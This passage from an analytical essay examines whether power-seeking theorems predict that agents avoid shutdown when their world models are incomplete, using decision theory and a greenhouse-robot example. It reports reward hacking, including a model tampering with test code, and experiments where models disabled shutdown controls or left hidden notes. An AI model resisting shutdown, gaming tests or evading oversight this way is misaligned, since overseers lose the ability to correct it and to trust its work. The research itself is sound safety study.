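Counting the reward for shutdown only once also matters. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent stays in a terminal state forever and collects that state's reward at every step. An agent with a high reward for shutdown would therefore have much more reason to shut down than if it collected the reward once. Swapping that reward with the reward of a state the agent can visit only every second step might not change its choice.

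The argument also seems to need an unlisted assumption. Krakovna and Kramár reason that permuting the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change any reward the agent received in training. But compatibility requires the agent's training actions to be the best ones. If an untried action led from a training state to an unvisited state, giving the unvisited state a very high reward could make the untried action better, and the permuted goal would no longer be compatible. The proof works if the agent can't reach the unvisited states during training.

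### Whether a discovered state can count as unvisited

In this theorem, the agent's goal already assigns a reward to an unvisited state, and the agent knows how to get there. A state outside the agent's model has neither property until the agent discovers it. It can count as an unvisited state only if the agent discovers it before the choice about shutdown and the agent's old goal doesn't determine its value.

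Suppose the greenhouse robot trains only in summer, so all its winter options are new. It has one way to shut down and six ways to stay on indefinitely. If the robot knows about all six, the theorem guarantees a share of 6/7 for staying on. If its model combines them into one state, a theorem applied to that model guarantees only 1/2. Discovering the six later raises the guarantee if each can have its own reward, but not if the robot copies the old value to all of them.

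New options also often turn up next to familiar ones. The tenant has cooked in the kitchen all year without climbing out of the window. If we judge this behavior by what was truly best, it rules out a goal that values the fire escape above everything else, since a tenant with that goal should have gone out there months ago. But a tenant who didn't know about the fire escape could have had that goal and behaved the same way. If we define compatibility by what seemed best in the agent's model at the time, the agent's ignorance makes more goals compatible with its past behavior.

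This helps the case for transfer, but only if agents acquire such varied goals. Equal likelihood is the least plausible of Krakovna and Kramár's assumptions here. An agent that has learned to like coins will probably also like a new kind of coin, because learning systems extend what they learn to similar cases. The values it gives to newly discovered states therefore depend on which old states they resemble.

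### Reward as a cause of behavior

In 2022, Turner warned against treating reward as a trained agent's goal. During reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded behavior. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin may come to care about trash and bins without caring about the reward signal. Turner and Tadepalli mention this point in a footnote and say they use "reward function" loosely.

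The warning undermines any prediction that treats a trained agent as an optimal policy for its reward function, but not Theorem 3.6, which concerns only whether permuting the settings of the training process changes the outcomes. Reward can be one of those settings even if no agent has it as a goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change what they care about.

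But it is then harder to know whether a swap will redirect the agent. Suppose an agent in Montezuma's Revenge collects keys for a long time before it first sees a sword. By then it may have learned to seek keys wherever it goes. Making swords more valuable would have redirected an agent that explored widely from the start, but it might not redirect this one, because an agent that never picks up a sword never gets the larger reward. An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would be easier to redirect, since it would go after swords as soon as it learned that they gave more reward.

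In a later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner separates two things that people call reward hacking. An agent may try to increase the reward signal itself, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Or it may find an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test straight into a program. He thinks nearly all observed cases are the second kind. In one experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gradually nudged the language model Claude toward altering its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

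Turner has also withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that an agent can't learn to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 already seemed to aim for whatever the task's scoring rewarded, even tampering with test code. If that is right, changing how a coding task is scored may redirect such models quite easily, though the reader doubted that this aim extended much beyond coding.

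### Experiments with different goals

A direct test of retargetability would be to train the same system many times, with the rewards permuted each time, and count how often it keeps its options open. The closest recent experiments cover only parts of this.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a training process whose target can be swapped. The researchers trained three copies of the language model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They put each copy in a workspace with documents that gave the three parties' conflicting preferences, and told it to act for its assigned party. They kept only the runs whose final action matched that party's preference. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal, and trained it on the results.

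This process resembles the theorem's swaps, since the same steps produce a different agent when the target changes. But the researchers built the models to test a method for detecting whom a model is trying to please. They redirected each model by selecting the behavior they wanted, so the model didn't have to discover anything. Staying in operation is also no more useful for one target than for another.

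In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the task instead of the training. They gave ten language models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling shutdown controls, taking another team's computing credits or leaving hidden notes for future sessions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, and three tasks accounted for 85%.

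The models' rate of taking the shortcut rose most, by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, when the researchers blocked the official procedure so that only the shortcut could complete the task. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Shortcuts remained far from common across tasks.

These low rates don't contradict Theorem 3.6, because the rules forbade the shortcut in most conditions and the seven tasks are not permutations of one another. A closer test would keep the workspace the same and change only the final state the model is told to reach, such as a machine left running in one version and shut down in another. The researchers could also test the effect of discovery by hiding some routes to those final states, so that the model could find them only while working.

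## Agents that expect to make discoveries

So far, the greenhouse robot has treated its model as complete when deciding whether to stay on, but people often allow for what they don't know. A student who is unsure what to study may choose a broad course because she expects to find interests she can't yet name. An agent that reasoned like this might keep its options open without representing any of the undiscovered states, so a power-seeking tendency could return even though its model is coarse.

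An agent has a reason to do this only if it expects to make discoveries that it can then use or ignore, and thinks some of them may be better than what it already has. Knowing that its model is incomplete is not enough. Decision theorists have worked out several parts of this reasoning.

### Choosing a menu before knowing what you will want

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among menus from which a person will later pick one item. His main axiom, *preference for flexibility*, is that removing items from a menu never makes it better. He also allows a menu to be strictly better than each of two smaller menus that combine to form it.

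Suppose someone is booking a dinner several months ahead. One restaurant serves only fish, another only pasta, and a third serves both. A diner who knows she will want fish gains nothing from the third restaurant. If she strictly prefers it to each of the others, she must be unsure what she will want. Kreps proves that, under weak further conditions, a person with such preferences chooses as if the value of a menu x were

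V(x) = the sum over s of [the highest U(b, s) among the items b in x]

Each s is a *subjective state*, a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is how much the diner would like item b in that state. If fish is worth 1 and pasta 0 in one state, and fish is worth 0 and pasta 1 in another, then a menu with only one of the dishes is worth 1 and a menu with both is worth 2.

Kreps derives the subjective states from the diner's choices instead of starting with a list of things that might happen, and he later offered the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies. The diner may have no idea what could change her mind, but she acts as if she had a list of possible moods. Nehring (1999) similarly treats a preference for flexibility as a possible sign that someone expects contingencies she can't foresee.

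Her choices among menus of dishes don't determine the list, however. Suppose there are three dishes and she always prefers a longer menu. One list that fits has three moods, in each of which a different dish is worth 1 and the others 0. Another also has three moods, but she ranks the dishes strictly in each:

| | Mood 1 | Mood 2 | Mood 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dish B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
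| Dish C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With this second list, a menu of one dish is worth 3, two dishes 5, and all three 6, so longer menus are again better.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) solves this problem by putting lotteries on the menus. For example, suppose a menu offers dish A and a coin toss between B and C, and we add a coin toss between A and C. The addition is worthless under the first list, but it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5 under the second. We can therefore reject one of the lists by checking whether the diner prefers the larger menu.

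Their main axiom, *indifference to randomization*, is that permission to choose among a menu's items by lottery neither adds to the menu's value nor reduces it. Together with some standard conditions, this gives an essentially unique set of subjective states, as long as each future taste obeys expected-utility theory. The number of states then measures how uncertain the diner is about what she will want. (Two of the paper's other results needed stronger axioms, which Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) supplied in a correction.)

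Neither theory explains why an agent should value flexibility. Kreps's axiom doesn't require a longer menu ever to be strictly better, so even a diner who is certain she will want fish satisfies it. The agent's model must also distinguish the items on a menu. A greenhouse robot that knows about three levels of watering, but not which it will prefer, could value keeping all three available. But if its model has a single state for staying on, that state is only one item on the menu, and the robot can't express a preference for having six items.

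Dekel and colleagues don't take a position on whether the agent foresees its subjective states or only acts as if it did. Ahn and Sarver (2013) compare a person's choice of menu with what she later picks from it, and identify when she has completely overlooked some future tastes. For example, if a robot wouldn't give up anything to keep all three watering levels available, but then chose different levels in different winters, its later choices would show that it had failed to anticipate how its preferences could vary.

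### Reverse Bayesianism

Someone who makes a discovery must fit the new possibility into her old beliefs. In the usual Bayesian account, an agent learns by ruling possibilities out, and an event with probability 0 keeps that probability. Zabell (1992) points out that an event nobody has suspected poses a different problem from one that people have considered and given probability 0.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for these cases. They define a state as a full specification of which consequence each action would have. With two medicines, each of which may work or fail, there are four states. If a patient then discovers a new side effect that either medicine could have instead, there are nine. The rule is that the old states keep their relative probabilities. In this example, the patient gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2:

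| Old medicine, new medicine | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Works, works | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Works, fails | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fails, works | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Fails, fails | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| At least one has the side effect | Not represented | 0.20 |

"Works, works" was twice as likely as "works, fails" before the discovery, and it still is.

Discovering a new action refines the old states, whereas discovering the side effect adds possibilities they didn't cover. A third medicine that can work or fail splits each of the four old states in two, making eight. The patient might divide the old probability of 0.40 into 0.10 and 0.30, but the total is still 0.40.

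The rule follows from two axioms about choices. *Invariant risk preferences* requires the patient to rank lotteries over familiar consequences as she did before. *Awareness consistency* requires her to rank two plans as before if their outcomes differ only in the old states. The second axiom is reasonable when the discovery isn't evidence about the old states. But if a side effect suggests that a drug works differently from how doctors thought, the patient might have good reason to change the old ratios too.

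The axioms don't determine how much probability the new states get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's initial probabilities either.

The theory gives an agent no reason to keep options open before it makes the discovery. At every stage the agent acts as if its current list of states were complete, even if it has revised that list many times. Innes and Lascarides' learning agent, which draws on reverse Bayesianism, also keeps what it has learned when its model grows, but this concerns what to do after a discovery.

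### Giving a value to "none of the above"

*Awareness of Unawareness*, a later paper by Karni and Vierø (2017), adds a consequence called x, which means "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none. The two medicines now have nine states from the start, four that the patient can describe fully and five in which at least one medicine leads to x.

A bet that paid x in a state where nothing unknown turns up could never be settled, so Karni and Vierø allow x as a payoff only in the other five states. Their *separability* axiom says that the patient's ranking of payoffs in those five states doesn't depend on what she would receive in the four familiar ones. If she also satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, her choices reveal a probability for each state and a utility u for x, which is high if the unknown excites her and low if she fears it.

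Suppose the old medicine works with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails, and long use has convinced the patient that it has no unknown effects. The new one works with probability 0.63, fails with probability 0.27 and has an unknown effect with probability 0.1. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and an unknown effect u, the old medicine is worth 0.6 and the new one 0.63 + 0.1u. The patient prefers the new medicine if u is above −0.3 and the old one if u is below −0.3.

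A fearful patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to work and still take the old one. Karni and Vierø treat this as evidence that a person knows she is unaware of something, because a person who considered only success and failure would take the medicine she had bet on.

Knowing that there are things she is unaware of can therefore lead the patient to seek the unknown or avoid it, and the axioms permit any value of u. The axioms also don't determine how a discovery changes her expectation of further ones. Mapping a new region of the earth leaves fewer regions to find, so the probability of x naturally falls. But the probability may rise after a discovery like that of DNA's structure, which raised questions nobody had thought to ask.

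This theory also differs from the greenhouse example because the unknown side effect happens to the patient, who cannot choose or refuse it. Karni and Vierø leave agents that anticipate new actions to future work. A model of an agent that expects to find new options must include both Kreps's later choice from a menu and Karni and Vierø's beliefs about items that have no names yet.

### Six outcomes without names

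In the basic greenhouse example, the robot knows two ways to shut down and the reward for each, but it can't name any of the six outcomes it could actually reach by staying on. It expects that staying on will reveal six outcomes, with independent rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and that it can then choose among them.

The chance that all six rewards are below v is v⁶, so the best of the six is worth 6/7 on average. The robot stays on if both shutdown rewards are below 6/7, which has probability

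(6/7)² = 36/49, or about 0.73

A fully informed robot stays on with probability 0.75. The robot that ignores future discoveries and values staying on at the average of the six true rewards does so with probability only 0.26, or 0.25 if it doesn't know that average and uses 1/2 instead. Expecting discoveries restores most of the tendency to stay on, although the robot's model still has no separate states for the six outcomes.

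The robot that expects discoveries also makes the same choice as a fully informed robot with the same rewards in about 84% of cases, compared with about 51% for the robot that ignores discoveries.

This result concerns an average over rewards, but the power-seeking theorems require a tendency in every orbit. Suppose all eight true rewards lie between 0.9 and 1. The robot shuts down for every arrangement of those rewards, because it can get at least 0.9 for certain by shutting down and expects only 6/7, or about 0.86, from staying on. A fully informed robot would stay on for three quarters of the arrangements. The robot's expectation is too low, but it cannot discover this from its model.

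Its choice also depends on how many outcomes it expects, whatever the true number is:

| Unnamed outcomes expected | Value of staying on | Probability of staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 6/7 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 20/21 | 0.91 |

A robot that expects twenty outcomes stays on more often than one that knows there are six.

The robot might instead skip the calculation and give the unknown a single value u, as Karni and Vierø's patient does. It then stays on with probability u². If u is 1, the highest possible reward, it always stays on, much as R-MAX always tries what is unfamiliar. If u is 0, the lowest possible reward, and staying on offers nothing else, it always shuts down. If the robot also has a familiar way of staying on with value 1/2, setting u to 0 only removes the extra incentive to stay on, and the probability is 0.25 again. The robot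 is more likely to stay on than to shut down only if u exceeds about 0.71.

The later free choice matters just as much. Suppose the robot expects to be able to choose among the six outcomes with probability q and otherwise to get one at random. Staying on is then worth 1/2 + 5q/14, and q must be above 0.58 for the robot to be more likely to stay on than to shut down. In the harder of the two searches considered earlier, the chance of ever making the discovery stays below 1/2, even if the robot can search without limit after deciding to stay on. A robot that understood this would value staying on at no more than 0.68 and would stay on with probability at most 0.46.

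### What past discoveries tell an agent

One could object that we chose all of these expectations. The robot's model doesn't imply that there are six unnamed outcomes, that their rewards are uniform, or that the robot will be able to pick the one it wants. Under other assumptions the robot would usually shut down, and these assumptions are about the parts of the world that it doesn't represent.

One could reply that an agent can learn from its past discoveries. Statisticians do something similar when they estimate how many kinds of things they haven't yet seen. Bunge and Fitzpatrick's *Estimating the Number of Species* reviews methods that apply to animal species, the dies used to strike an ancient coin, and the words an author knows. So an estimate of the number of unknown kinds isn't always arbitrary, though the same past record supports different predictions under different models.

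The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule in 1838. As Karni and Vierø report it, after N observations of t different kinds, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is

1/(N + t + 1)

Suppose one robot has seen the same outcome in each of twenty winters, while another has seen a new outcome every winter. De Morgan's rule gives the first robot a probability of 1/22 of seeing something new next winter, and the second only 1/41. This seems backward for an inventive agent, because its many discoveries ought to make it expect more.

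The Pitman–Yor process, one of the established models listed in Smithson's *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces* (2019), can reverse the order. With typical settings (a concentration of 1 and a discount of 1/2), the probability of a new kind is (1 + t/2)/(N + 1), which is about 0.07 for the first robot and 0.52 for the second. Smithson notes that there are very few guidelines for forming beliefs about an incomplete list of possibilities.

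All of these methods also assume that new observations resemble the old ones in the relevant respects. A robot could reasonably use its experience of twenty winters in one greenhouse to predict the next winter there, but it would have less reason to use that experience to predict what it could do after someone invents a new kind of greenhouse.

The statistical methods estimate the number of new kinds but not their value. A separate record of whether its past discoveries were useful could help an agent estimate that value. To estimate controllability, it would also need to know how often it had been able to act on what it found. A good record would give a robot evidence for staying on, but a robot with the same model and a worse record would have evidence for shutting down.

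The agent also has to compare what it might discover under each option. Permanent shutdown is a special case, because an agent that is off can't discover or choose anything. When both options leave the agent running, knowing that it is missing something may not give it a reason to prefer either one. For example, a tenant who doesn't know what is outside her kitchen window might want to keep the window for uses she hasn't thought of. But if it were bricked up, the new wall could also have uses she hasn't thought of.

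### Leaving unwanted options unused

Another reply doesn't require estimating the value of discoveries. If an agent can ignore any option it doesn't want, which economists call *free disposal*, then finding more options can't make it worse off. Suppose the best familiar way of staying on is worth k and a discovery turns out to be worth V. The agent will take whichever is better, so its expected value is the average of max(k, V), which is never less than k and is greater if V has some chance of exceeding k. The agent can know that this freedom has some value without knowing how many discoveries there will be or whether most will be good.

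This reason may be very weak. If the familiar way of staying on is worth 0.5, and the robot has a 1% chance of finding one worth 0.9, the possible discovery adds 0.004. The robot's probability of staying on rises from 0.25 to about 0.254. Free disposal can settle a tie, but to judge whether a possible discovery outweighs a better shutdown reward or the loss from waiting, the agent needs the estimates that this reply was meant to avoid.

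The argument also assumes that the agent can choose whether to use what it discovers. A patient can't choose whether to use a drug's side effects. Similarly, if staying on exposes the robot to floods, diseases or power surges it has never imagined, these are unknown consequences of staying on rather than options it can decline. The robot may then have a reason to shut down, and assigning a low value to the unknown is a sensible precaution.

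Free disposal can fail even for real options. Dekel and colleagues give three reasons to prefer a shorter menu:

- *Strategy.* Other people may respond to what an agent could do. A seller who can still back out of a sale may get a worse price than one who can't.
- *Temptation.* Someone may expect to choose an item she now wishes she wouldn't. If she is tempted by both sweet and salty snacks, adding a salty snack to a menu of one healthy and one sweet snack gives her another way to go wrong.
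- *Complexity.* A longer menu can take more effort to understand than the extra items are worth.

The fire escape is another counterexample. Keeping the window preserves an option for both the tenant and a burglar. She can decide never to use it, but she can't stop the burglar from getting in that way, so she may be safer if the landlord bricks it up.

Temptation is especially relevant to agents whose goals change when they make discoveries. Such an agent will make its later choice by the values it holds then, which may differ from its present ones. Dekel and colleagues therefore allow some subjective states to count against a menu, because in those states the agent does worse by its present standards as it does better by its future ones. If the robot expects a discovery to change its goal, it could prefer shutting down to giving its later self six new options.

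The robot could also expect to give each of the six new outcomes its old value for staying on. It would then foresee that it won't care which of them it gets. Free disposal holds for this robot, but choosing among the outcomes later is worth nothing to it, so it stays on with probability 1/3, the same as a robot that doesn't expect to discover anything.
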